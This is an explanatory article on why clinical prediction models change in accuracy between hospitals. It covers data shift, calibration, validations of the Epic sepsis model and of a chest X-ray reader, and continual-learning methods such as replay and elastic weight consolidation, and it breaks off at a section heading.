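# Continual learning and explainability for reliable clinical AI across hospitals

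## Why a clinical model's accuracy changes from one hospital to another

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses a patient's data to estimate something the clinician does not yet know, such as whether the patient has a disease or is about to develop one. Developers fit these models to the records of past patients, usually from a small number of hospitals, and a model's accuracy often changes when another hospital adopts it. Accuracy can also change at the original hospital as patients, machines and treatments change. Continual learning (updating the model on new data) is one way to respond to these changes, and explainability (finding out what a model's output depends on) is one way to check the model and its updates.

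The Epic Sepsis Model is a risk score of this kind. It uses the electronic health record to estimate whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software, released the model in 2018. It computes a new score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. Another model, hChestXR from the Istanbul company HeviAI, reads chest X-rays. From one frontal image, it gives a yes or no for each of seven findings, including pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung.

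### Three forms of data shift

Write x for everything the model receives about a patient and y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs among a hospital's patients. Data shift is a difference between the P(x, y) behind the training data and the P(x, y) that the model meets in use. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

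P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y given x) = P(y) · P(x given y),

and the usual names for data shift depend on which factor moves.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y given x) stays the same. For example, a hospital that replaces its X-ray machine may get images whose contrast and noise differ from those the model was trained on. A model that had learned the relation between x and y for all images would lose no accuracy, but a real model has learned it only for images like its training examples. However, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classifies scanner differences as a change in P(x given y), because the same tumour can look different on another machine, and warns that purely statistical alignment of the two sets of images may then fail.

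Label shift is a change in P(y). The share of patients who are sick differs between two hospitals, but sick patients look the same in both. A specialist referral centre and a small community hospital might differ in this way.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the same inputs correspond to a different risk. A new treatment that lowers mortality causes this kind of shift. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a COVID-19 mortality model trained on patients from before vaccination, which would dangerously overestimate the risk of death afterwards. Concept shift can also exist between two hospitals at the same time. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists different standards of care and unrecorded patient characteristics among the causes.

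In real hospitals, these forms of shift occur together. A hospital that opens a cancer ward will see different blood counts, and the same count may also carry a different risk than before. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a method built for only covariate shift or only concept shift cannot handle both at once.

### How a model can keep its ranking and lose its calibration

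The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can keep the same AUROC and still give nearly everyone the wrong risk.

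Suppose a model gives each patient a high, medium or low score. Of the patients with the outcome it predicts, 60% score high, 30% medium and 10% low. Of those without it, 10% score high, 30% medium and 60% low. These shares are the same at hospitals A and B, but 200 of 1,000 patients have the outcome at A and 50 of 1,000 at B. The developers used data from A to set the predicted risk for each score.

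| Score | A: with / without outcome | Predicted risk (fitted at A) | B: with / without outcome | Observed risk at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 / 80 | 60% | 30 / 95 | 24% |
| Medium | 60 / 240 | 20% | 15 / 285 | 5% |
| Low | 20 / 480 | 4% | 5 / 570 | 0.9% |

AUROC is 0.825 at both hospitals because it does not depend on the number of sick patients. Counting ties as half, it is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.30. But the model is poorly calibrated at B, where it predicts 158 cases in total and 50 occur. If staff act on every high score, the share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is 60% at A and 24% at B. Nurses answering the alerts notice the PPV.

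When only P(y) changes, the model's predictions can be corrected without retraining. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome at every score change by the same factor, the ratio of the two hospitals' overall odds, which is (50/950) ÷ (200/800), or about 0.21. The high group's odds fall from 1.5 to 0.316, which is a risk of 24%. Concept shift generally can't be corrected with a single factor.

*Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* tested a model by leaving out each hospital in turn. The AUROC was 0.82, with no measurable heterogeneity between hospitals, but the gap between average predicted and average observed risk varied a good deal. Most of that variation came from one hospital with few patients, so it may be partly noise.

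A change in prevalence leaves AUROC the same only if sick patients and healthy patients each look the same as before, and often they do not. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, silently ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. Among patients triaged as less urgent, 0.1% had sepsis and AUROC was 0.95. Among those needing immediate care, 18.2% had sepsis and AUROC was 0.74, presumably because very ill patients without sepsis have many of the same abnormal readings. On calibration, they note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of AI for predicting sepsis after surgery, found that only 9 of 45 studies explicitly analyzed calibration.

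### The Epic sepsis model outside its developer's tests

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019; sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Clinicians had failed to give timely antibiotics to only 183 of the patients with sepsis it did flag.

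Part of this gap comes from differences in how Epic and the researchers defined the outcome y, rather than from data shift between hospitals. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can score well on that test by detecting cases that staff have already recognised. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two groups had defined sepsis and its timing differently.

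Comparing hospitals within one study gives cleaner evidence. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list nine hospitals where a single research team had tested the first version of the Epic sepsis model. AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the two lowest values came from the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12%. The model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had several illnesses or cancer, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65.

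Conditions at a single hospital can also change within weeks. In April 2020, less than a month after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the sepsis model's alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives data shift as a possible cause but also notes that even accurate alerts disrupt care when a hospital is short-staffed.

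Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different algorithm, gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. Each hospital can also fine-tune its own copy of the model on its past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems.

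| Health system | Sepsis incidence | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | PPV at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version outperformed the first at every site, but differences between hospitals remained. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. A hospital like Michigan that used Emory's threshold of 37 would catch well under 60% of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects sepsis more easily when patients arrive with it than when it develops during a long, complicated stay, which would explain the weaker results at the two systems made up only of specialist referral centres. Local laboratory routine also affects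 the results, because the model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this requirement excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the evaluation. All four systems had fine-tuned their copies beforehand, so the study cannot show how much the fine-tuning contributed.

The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the version without local tuning at three hospitals in the Boston area. The model's AUROC was 0.86 when judged by one peak score per hospital stay, but 0.62 when judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Dutta and colleagues kept the patients and model the same and obtained AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three standard definitions of sepsis. A gap between two published AUROCs is therefore weak evidence of data shift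 unless both studies scored predictions in the same way and used the same definition of sepsis.

### A chest X-ray reader at four hospitals

In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) ran hChestXR, a commercial AI system for reading chest X-rays, unchanged on images from 940 patients at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. The hospitals used X-ray machines from several manufacturers. Radiologists checked each finding against a CT scan. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), sensitivity (the share of true cases that the software found) ranged from 69% to 91% between hospitals. Positive predictive value (the share of the software's positive results that were correct) ranged from 14% to 89%.

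Differences in prevalence explain most of that wide range in PPV. Pleural effusion was present in 4.3% of patients at one hospital and 32.9% at another. With the software's overall sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 87%, those two rates would give PPVs of about 23% and 76%. Differences in sensitivity and specificity between hospitals would have to account for the rest. Because some hospitals had very few positive cases, Basar and colleagues do not attribute those differences to the scanners or any other single cause. All the patients had also needed a CT scan, so they were probably sicker than the usual X-ray patient. The software gave only yes-or-no answers, so nobody could calculate AUROC or calibration.

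Some models lose little accuracy on outside data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, includes a chest CT model whose AUROC was 0.91 internally and 0.90 externally. A single model can also do worse in one outside group of patients and better in another. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 review, lists one with an AUROC of 0.720 in its own data, 0.577 in one outside group and 0.798 in another. A hospital cannot tell in advance whether a model's accuracy will fall, hold steady or rise, which is the practical reason to test it locally before use.

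### Locked models, continual learning and explainability

Most deployed clinical models are locked, meaning their parameters stay fixed until someone releases a new version. One reason is that a validation study, and traditionally a regulator's clearance, applies to a particular version. The protocol of one chest X-ray trial, *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, locks its models because results from models that changed halfway would describe a mixture of versions. Updating also requires new outcome labels, which for images means paying experts to annotate them. A model in use also alters its own future training data. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes how an alert prompts treatment, the patient never develops sepsis, and the record shows a high-risk patient with a good outcome. A model naively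 retrained on such records will learn that patients like this one are at low risk.

Continual learning means repeatedly updating an existing model on data from new sites or later periods. One working example is HERACLES, which identifies sepsis cases from hospital records after discharge, for quality monitoring. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* reports that HERACLES's developers kept training it on a growing registry of annotated cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases flagged, rose to 0.71 and then settled at 0.68, so more data did not bring steady improvement. A model can also lose accuracy on earlier hospitals' patients as it learns from new hospitals, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

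Explainability methods describe what a model's output depends on. The most common kind produces attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to one prediction. For a sepsis score, blood pressure and white cell count might have the highest attributions. For an X-ray, attributions are usually shown as a saliency map, which colours the regions that influenced the output. Huang and colleagues recommend such methods for finding shortcuts, which are features that predict the outcome in the training hospitals for reasons unrelated to the disease. A high attribution for white cell count means that the sepsis score depends on it, but does not show whether that dependence is medically sound.

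When does updating a model make it more reliable, given that an update can also make it worse? And what, if anything, can we learn from explanations about an update's effect that we can't learn from accuracy and calibration?

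## What a model gains and loses when it is trained at one hospital after another

Hospitals often cannot share patient records, but they can share a model. Hospital A trains a model and passes its parameters to hospital B, which trains them further on its own patients' data and passes the result to hospital C. *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026) suggests that smaller hospitals could adopt a large hospital's model if they lack the data, labels and computing power to build their own.

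Training a model at one hospital after another is domain-incremental learning, because the task stays the same and only the source of the data changes. Teaching a model new diagnoses one after another is a different problem, which *A clinical deep learning framework for continually learning from cardiac signals* tested separately on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

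### How training at hospital B overwrites what the model learned at hospital A

A model's parameters are the numbers that turn a patient's data into an output, and a neural network can have millions of them. Training at A repeats one step many times: take a batch of A's patients, compute the loss L_A (a measure of how far the outputs are from the recorded outcomes), and move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With θ for the parameters and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step,

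θ ← θ − η ∇L_A(θ).

After enough steps the parameters reach values θ_A at which L_A is low. Training at B starts from θ_A and follows the same rule with L_B in place of L_A, so A's patients no longer enter the calculation. Training therefore makes changes that lower the loss for B's patients even if they raise it for A's. Because the same parameters produce the outputs for both hospitals, accuracy at A can fall, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

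A model with one parameter shows how the damage builds up. Suppose the parameter is the weight on blood lactate in a sepsis score, and the best weight is 2 at hospital A and 1 at hospital B. Suppose also that the avoidable loss at each hospital grows with the square of the distance from its best weight, and that each training step at B closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. If the weight starts at 2, it is 1 + 0.9^t after t steps at B.

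After 10 steps the weight is 1.35. The model has removed 88% of its avoidable loss at B, and its loss at A has risen by 42% of the increase that a complete switch to B's weight would cause. After 30 steps the weight is 1.04, and these figures are 99.8% at B and 92% at A. Most of the gain at B comes before most of the damage at A, so a short training run or a low learning rate already limits forgetting.

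A network with many parameters may have settings that work well at both hospitals, depending on the type of data shift between them. Under covariate shift, a flexible enough model could fit both hospitals, so forgetting is a fault of the training procedure. Under concept shift, the same inputs carry different risks at each hospital, so a model that predicts the correct risks for B's patients must predict the wrong ones for some of A's, unless the hospital is also an input.

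*Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging* measured forgetting in a program that finds lung nodules on CT scans as it was trained on images from one scanner after another. Without a method to prevent forgetting, the program became less accurate on older scanners, most clearly scanner G, some time after images from scanner H began to arrive. Its accuracy on scanner H was similar with or without such a method. A hospital that tests an updated model only on its own patients therefore cannot tell whether the model has got worse elsewhere.

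### The accuracy matrix

To detect forgetting, the developers must keep a test set from every hospital and test each version of the model on all of them. With the hospitals numbered 1 to T in the order of training, let R(i, j) be the model's score on test patients from hospital j after training at hospital i. Each row of the matrix R contains the scores of one version of the model, and each column contains the scores on one hospital's patients.

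The last row contains the scores of the newest version, and its mean is the average accuracy:

Average accuracy = (1/T) · Σ R(T, j), summed over j = 1 to T.

Backward transfer compares a hospital's score at the end of the sequence with its score just after the model trained there. A negative value means forgetting:

Backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], summed over j = 1 to T − 1.

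Forward transfer measures how much the earlier hospitals help at a hospital where the model has not yet trained. It compares the score on arrival with a baseline b(j), usually the score of an untrained model:

Forward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)], summed over j = 2 to T.

The following AUROCs are invented. A model trains at hospital A, then B, then C.

| Version of the model | A's patients | B's patients | C's patients |
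|---|---|---|---|
| After A | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| After B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| After C | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Average accuracy is (0.72 + 0.79 + 0.84) / 3, or 0.78. Backward transfer is the mean of 0.72 − 0.86 and 0.79 − 0.85, or −0.10. Forward transfer is the mean of 0.74 − 0.50 and 0.75 − 0.50, or about 0.25, but this mostly shows that a trained model beats chance, since an untrained model has an AUROC of 0.50. C's column is more informative because it shows the AUROC rising from 0.70 to 0.75 when the model trains at B, before it has trained on any patients from C.

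The diagonal entries (0.86, 0.85 and 0.84) average 0.85. A study that tests each version only at the hospital where it was just trained would report this figure, although the final version averages 0.78 across the three hospitals. If the hospitals had locked the first version, the average would have been 0.77. Sequential training raised the average slightly here, but it lowered the score at A from 0.86 to 0.72.

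The matrix shows changes only in the score that fills it. In the previous section's example, the model had the same AUROC at both hospitals, but the outcome occurred in 20% of patients at A and 5% at B. If the model trained at B until its predicted risks were correct there, every AUROC in the matrix could stay at 0.825, but the model would predict about 67 cases among A's 1,000 patients, where 200 occur. A second matrix filled with a measure of calibration would show this error.

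### One shared model or a copy at each hospital

Forgetting harms A's patients only if A uses a later version of the model. If all three hospitals in the example switch to the newest version after each round of training, A's AUROC drops from 0.86 to 0.72. If each hospital keeps the version saved right after training on its own patients, the AUROCs at A, B and C are 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84.

A hospital that keeps its own copy might accept a model trained at several other hospitals because of what the model learned there. C could also have taken the first version directly from A and trained it only on C's patients, which is site-specific fine-tuning. Suppose, again with an invented number, that this gives an AUROC of 0.82 at C. Training at B first then adds 0.02 to the AUROC at C. If training at B had erased something learned at A that C needed, it could have lowered the AUROC at C instead. For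 example, A might be a referral centre whose X-rays often show metal implants in the spine, which B rarely sees. After training at B, the model may no longer read such images well, and C would discover the problem when a patient with an implant arrives.

*Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning* (Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar trade-off, in which training a model on one institution's patients makes it less accurate on patients from elsewhere. A hospital treats only its own patients, but the lost accuracy may still matter if those patients change, for instance when it merges with another hospital.

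Separate copies also leave every hospital with a different version to validate. The benefits are uneven, because the first hospital gets nothing from the later ones unless the model is trained there again.

### A breathing-tube model at 23 hospitals

An endotracheal tube carries air from a ventilator into a patient's windpipe. Its tip should sit above the carina, where the windpipe divides, because a tube that goes too deep may fill only one lung. In *International Retrospective Observational Study of Continual Learning for AI* (NEJM AI, December 2025), Chen and colleagues tested continual learning on a model that measures the distance from tip to carina on a chest X-ray.

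Osaka Metropolitan University, one of the participating institutions, describes the study's design in *Improving Medical AI Accuracy through Continual Learning* (2025). The researchers used X-rays, mostly taken in 2021, from 2,313 adults at 23 hospitals in 12 countries. Each hospital supplied about 50 images for training. The error is the difference between the model's distance measurement and the radiologists' measurement.

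| Model | Further training | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 16.39 mm |
| Site-specific fine-tuning | About 50 images from the hospital that will use it | 12.49 mm |
| Continual learning | About 50 images at each hospital in turn | 10.58 mm |

The model trained at one hospital after another had a mean error 35% lower than the original model and 15% lower than models fine-tuned at a single site. Fine-tuning on fifty local images alone reduced the error by 3.90 mm, about two thirds of the total 5.81 mm improvement. The remaining 1.91 mm came from training at other hospitals.

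This extra gain may have come from the sequence of hospitals or just from the amount of data. By the time the model reached the last of 23 hospitals, it had trained on about 1,100 images from the other 22, while the copy with site-specific fine-tuning had only its 50 local images. The newsletter Doctor Penguin, co-written by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, who invited the Osaka team to join the study, reports in *Week 262* that accuracy improved as more hospitals contributed. Either explanation fits this result, because each additional hospital brought both a new source and another 50 labelled images.

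Pooled training, in which one model learns from all the images together, would help to separate the two, but Osaka Metropolitan University lists only the three models in the table. The study therefore supports joining a sequence of hospitals over relying on 50 local images, which is the choice many hospitals face. It does not support the claim that sequential training matches pooled training.

Doctor Penguin also argues that the method is simpler than federated learning, in which hospitals train at the same time and a central server repeatedly averages their parameters. This seems right logistically, since the model needs only one handover per hospital, but the claim is not about accuracy.

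Neither account gives results for other hospital orders, or errors at early hospitals after the model had trained at later ones. In Doctor Penguin's description, the model trains at each new hospital before staff would use it there. The 10.58 mm figure is therefore probably the error at hospitals where the model had recently trained, which is the diagonal of the accuracy matrix. This is good evidence for giving each hospital its own copy, but little evidence about a shared model, because forgetting would appear only below the diagonal.

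The clinical value of the extra 1.91 mm is also uncertain. According to *AI model adapts adult X-rays for neonates* (Yesil, 2026), a tube one centimetre out of place is a minor deviation in an adult. A small fall in the mean error could come from many tiny improvements that don't affect anyone's care, or from avoiding a few large errors that would have left a tube in a dangerous position.

### The same comparison in newborns

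In newborns, a one-centimetre error can be serious. *Repurposing Adult AI Radiograph Models for Neonatal Care Through Continual Learning*, a 2026 study in Nature Biomedical Engineering, adapted an adult breathing-tube model to 30 neonatal intensive care units. Each institution contributed between 100 and 300 X-rays, according to Qatar Day's *Sidra Medicine Joins Global Study Using AI to Improve Newborn Care* (2026). Yesil says 50 from each were used for training.

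The mean error in locating anatomical landmarks was 4.30 cm for the unadapted adult model, 1.29 cm after site-specific fine-tuning and 0.67 cm with continual learning. Continual learning had the lower error at 29 of the 30 units, so a few unusual hospitals can't explain the average. Detection of dangerously deep tubes improved at 27 units.

In newborns, continual learning roughly halved the error left by site-specific fine-tuning, compared with a 15% reduction in adults. One likely reason is that the adult model had mostly the same problem at every unit. Vishwanatha Rao, one of the study's lead researchers, makes the anatomical point in Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *KI erkennt Lage von Beatmungsschläuchen bei Säuglingen nach zusätzlichem Training genauer* (2026) that children are not small adults. X-rays of newborns from any of the 30 units help to correct this problem, so training at other hospitals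 adds a lot of useful data and moves the parameters in broadly the same direction. Forgetting should be mildest in this situation. The result is encouraging for moving a model to a new kind of patient, but it is weaker evidence that continual learning works across hospitals whose data conflict.

Yesil concludes that health systems do not need to pool sensitive data to build accurate tools for children. His comparisons can't show that pooling would add nothing, because neither comparison model was trained on pooled data. He is more cautious about patient outcomes, and notes that a retrospective study cannot show fewer complications.

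### How sequential training compares with pooled data

*Continual learning framework for a multicenter study with an application to electrocardiogram* included the missing comparisons. The researchers trained models to recognise abnormal heart rhythms from several ECG collections, one of which, PTB-XL, had a very different mix of rhythms from the others. They compared merged data, two forms of federated learning (FedAvg and FedProx), plain sequential training and a continual-learning method that protects against forgetting.

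| Training | Overall AUROC | AUROC on PTB-XL |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.901 | 0.751 |
| FedProx | 0.900 | 0.735 |
| Continual learning, largest collection first | 0.897 | Above 0.87 |

Continual learning came within 0.004 of the best overall AUROC and was the only method to exceed 0.87 on every collection. Federated learning did slightly better overall but much worse on PTB-XL, where its AUROC was about 0.75.

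Merging the data had a similar drawback, improving results on the other collections but lowering the AUROC on PTB-XL from 0.930 to 0.842. Researchers often treat pooled training as the best achievable result. *Lifelong nnU-Net*, a framework for testing continual learning on programs that outline organs in scans, uses a model trained on all the shuffled images as its upper bound. The ECG results suggest that such a bound can be reasonable for average performance but poor for an unusual hospital. Pooled training gives each patient the same weight, so the model can perform worse at a hospital that differs from the majority, even without any forgetting.

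### Why the order of hospitals matters

Unlike pooled training, sequential training has an order, and the last hospital has an advantage because no later training moves the parameters away from values that suit its patients. In the ECG study, plain sequential training from the smallest collection to the largest did best on the Shaoxing data, which came last. With the order reversed, it did best on CPSC2018, which then came last.

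The protected method also gave better results when the largest collection came first. A plausible explanation is that training on a large collection first gives the model patterns that remain useful at later hospitals, while a small last collection leaves fewer training steps to overwrite them.

A 2025 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* found that the order of the training data affected the performance of a model for metabolic syndrome, a combination of conditions such as abdominal obesity, high blood pressure and raised blood sugar. The study used hospital data from MIMIC and two non-hospital data sets, the American health survey NHANES and a proprietary data set. Continual learning did better than plain sequential training. The model reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the combined test set when it was trained on the hospital data first, and 0.79 when the order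 was reversed.

The makeup of the test set could produce a gap like this even if starting in a hospital had no special benefit, so the gap alone does not show that models should learn from hospitals first and the general population afterwards. Suppose a model classifies 88% of patients correctly in whichever setting it trained on last and 75% in the other, and that 80% of the test patients come from outside hospitals. Overall accuracy is then 85.4% if the model trains outside hospitals last and 77.6% if it trains in a hospital last. These numbers are invented, and overall AUROC is not a simple weighted average of the two settings, but the final training data would influence it in the same way.

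A combined AUROC also compares patients in one setting with patients in the other. If metabolic syndrome is more common among the hospital patients, a model can raise its AUROC by giving everyone in hospital a higher score, even if it ranks patients no better within either setting. Separate AUROCs for each data set, under both training orders, would show how much of the difference between 0.79 and 0.85 reflects better detection. With only one hospital data set, it would still be hard to say whether the benefit came from the hospital setting or from some other feature of MIMIC.

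The best order can also depend on the model's later task. *Privacy-Aware Continual Self-Supervised Learning on Multi-Window Chest Computed Tomography for Domain-Shift Robustness* trained a model on two groups of chest CT images before adapting it to two diagnostic tasks. Training on the first group and then the second gave the best accuracy for COVID-19, while the opposite order was most accurate for lung cancer. The paper links this to forgetting, since later training can partly overwrite features the model learned earlier.

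Developers may have little choice about the order of training, because hospitals join when their contracts, approvals and labelled data are ready. If each hospital keeps its own copy of the model, that copy can be trained last on that hospital's data, but a shared model can finish training at only one hospital. Developers can estimate how much the order matters by repeating the training in several random orders with hospitals whose data they already have. If a hospital's score varies more between orders than it improves over the locked model, whether that hospital benefits may depend mainly on its place in the order.

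## Methods for learning from a new hospital without forgetting the earlier ones

Plain sequential training can cause forgetting because nothing in the training at hospital B preserves the model's performance on hospital A's patients. Three methods address this by adding information from hospital A to the training at B. Replay uses some of A's patient records, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses a measure of how much each parameter mattered at A, and distillation uses the old model's outputs. Adapters instead leave the shared parameters unchanged and give each hospital a small set of trainable parameters.

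These methods also differ in how much they reveal about patients. Training on a record changes the model's parameters, so even the parameters carry some patient information. A model often fits its training patients slightly better than other people, so someone with the model file and a person's record can sometimes guess whether that person was in the training data. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit any one patient's influence, which puts a mathematical bound on this leak. None of the four methods includes such a bound. Developers who call one of them privacy-preserving usually mean only that raw records stay where they are.

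### Replay sends patient records

With replay, developers keep a buffer of examples from earlier hospitals and mix them into training at the new one. A common loss at the s-th hospital is

L = (1/s) · L_new + (1 − 1/s) · L_buffer.

At the second hospital, the new patients and the buffer get equal weight. At the third, the buffer gets two thirds of the weight because it represents the two earlier hospitals.

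If the buffer is small, the model may memorise the stored patients and still lose accuracy on A's other patients. Suppose B has 10,000 training patients, the buffer holds 500 of A's, and training pairs each new patient with a stored one. Each stored patient is then used about 20 times in every pass through B's data.

Theofilou, Thota and colleagues (2025), in *Stable-Drift*, tested replay on a program that detects COVID-19 on chest CT scans. They used two kinds of neural network, a Swin Transformer and the older ResNet-50, and trained each at one hospital and then at a second. The table gives the percentage of patients classified correctly.

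| Training | Swin, hospital 1 | Swin, hospital 2 | ResNet, hospital 1 | ResNet, hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 only | 94.2 | 88.2 | 93.2 | 88.7 |
| Then hospital 2, no replay | 51.8 | 95.3 | 71.6 | 69.9 |
| Then hospital 2, random replay | 92.2 | 90.7 | 87.3 | 79.0 |
| Then hospital 2, drift-guided replay | 92.5 | 93.8 | 88.1 | 89.3 |

Random replay and drift-guided replay each prevented nearly all the forgetting in the Swin model. With random replay, the ResNet performed worse at both hospitals than it had before the update. Drift-guided replay improved the ResNet by 0.6 points at hospital 2 but worsened it by 5 points at hospital 1, which makes it a poor choice for a shared model.

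Accuracy is also a weak measure here. Of hospital 2's 448 test patients, 395 did not have COVID-19, so a program that called everyone negative would score 88.2%, the same as the Swin model before the update. About 60% of patients at hospital 1 had COVID-19, compared with 10% at hospital 2. Some of the drop to 51.8% may therefore have occurred because the model had started predicting "negative" too often, and AUROC would help distinguish this from a lost ability to recognise the disease.

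Drift-guided replay chooses which of hospital 1's images to store by first fine-tuning a copy of the model at hospital 2 without replay. It then runs hospital 1's images through the original model and the fine-tuned copy, and measures how much each image's internal representation differs between them (one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over the last two layers). It fills the replay buffer with the 30 images that drifted most from each patient, starting with the patients whose images drifted most on average. If the hospitals could not pool their data, hospital 1 would have to send the model to hospital 2 and get it back before choosing its images. At hospital 1, the gain over random replay was 0.24 points for the Swin model and 0.84 for the ResNet, or about one and two of the 281 test patients, respectively. The gain at hospital 2 was larger, at 3 points for the Swin model and 10 for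 the ResNet.

The buffer held 30,000 images, about 10% of hospital 1's training images. At 30 images per patient, these came from roughly 1,000 of the hospital's 1,230 training patients. Sending out a small fraction of the images can therefore mean sending out data on most of the patients.

Earlier work also focused on what to store. CLOPS, the system in *A clinical deep learning framework for continually learning from cardiac signals*, kept the ECGs that were hardest to classify and replayed those the model was least certain about. Across data sets from three institutions, its average AUROC was 0.664, compared with 0.589 for plain training and 0.825 for training on everything at once. *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging* eliminated average forgetting with only 128 stored images in a program that outlines the heart on MRI scans from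 four manufacturers' machines. Its method chose images for variety in visual style, so by design it could not detect a change in the patients themselves, such as smaller lung nodules.

Developers can avoid sending raw records by storing features, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute from each record. Amrollahi and colleagues combined replay of these features with estimates of the uncertainty in each parameter, and tested the method on sepsis prediction with over 104,000 patients in four healthcare systems. Features are harder to read than records, but each set still comes from one patient and may allow someone to identify the patient or partly reconstruct the record. Stored features also become outdated if the layers that produced them keep training.

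### EWC sends importance weights

EWC replaces stored patients with a penalty. Training at the new hospital minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_old,i)²,

where θ_old,i is the value of parameter i when the model arrives, F_i is that parameter's importance at the earlier hospital, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

Take a model with one parameter, a new loss of (θ − 2)² and an old optimum of 0. The total is lowest where its derivative, 2(θ − 2) + λFθ, equals zero, so

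θ = 4 / (2 + λF).

With λF = 0, the parameter moves to 2, as in plain training. With λF = 2 it stops at 1, and with λF = 18 it stops at 0.2, where the model retains nearly all it learned from the earlier hospitals but learns almost nothing from the new one.

The penalty has this form because θ_old is a local minimum of the old loss. Near θ_old, the old loss rises by half its curvature times the squared distance from θ_old. If F equals the curvature and λ is 1, the penalty matches this rise, so training behaves as if A's patients were still in the training data. In the example, an old loss of θ² has a curvature of 2, and the sum θ² + (θ − 2)² is lowest at θ = 1.

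Developers usually estimate F with the Fisher information. For each earlier patient, they calculate the slope of the loss with respect to the parameter and square it, then average the squares across patients. They square before averaging because the slopes from different patients roughly cancel at θ_old.

This approximation fails when parameters move far from their old values, because the curvature describes the old loss only near those values. It also treats each parameter separately. Suppose two inputs always rise and fall together, so that only the sum of their weights matters, and the old loss is (θ₁ + θ₂)² with both weights starting at 0. The loss has a curvature of 2 in each weight. Raising both weights by 1 increases the old loss by 4, but the penalty is only 2. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the old loss unchanged, but the penalty is still 2. EWC therefore permits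 some damaging changes and resists some harmless ones, and a clinical network may have millions of parameters that interact in this way.

For privacy, EWC can require little sharing beyond what plain sequential training already involves. Hospital A can calculate F on its own computers and send one extra number per parameter. These numbers are averages over many patients, but without differential privacy there is no guarantee about what they reveal.

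### Replay and EWC on intensive-care records

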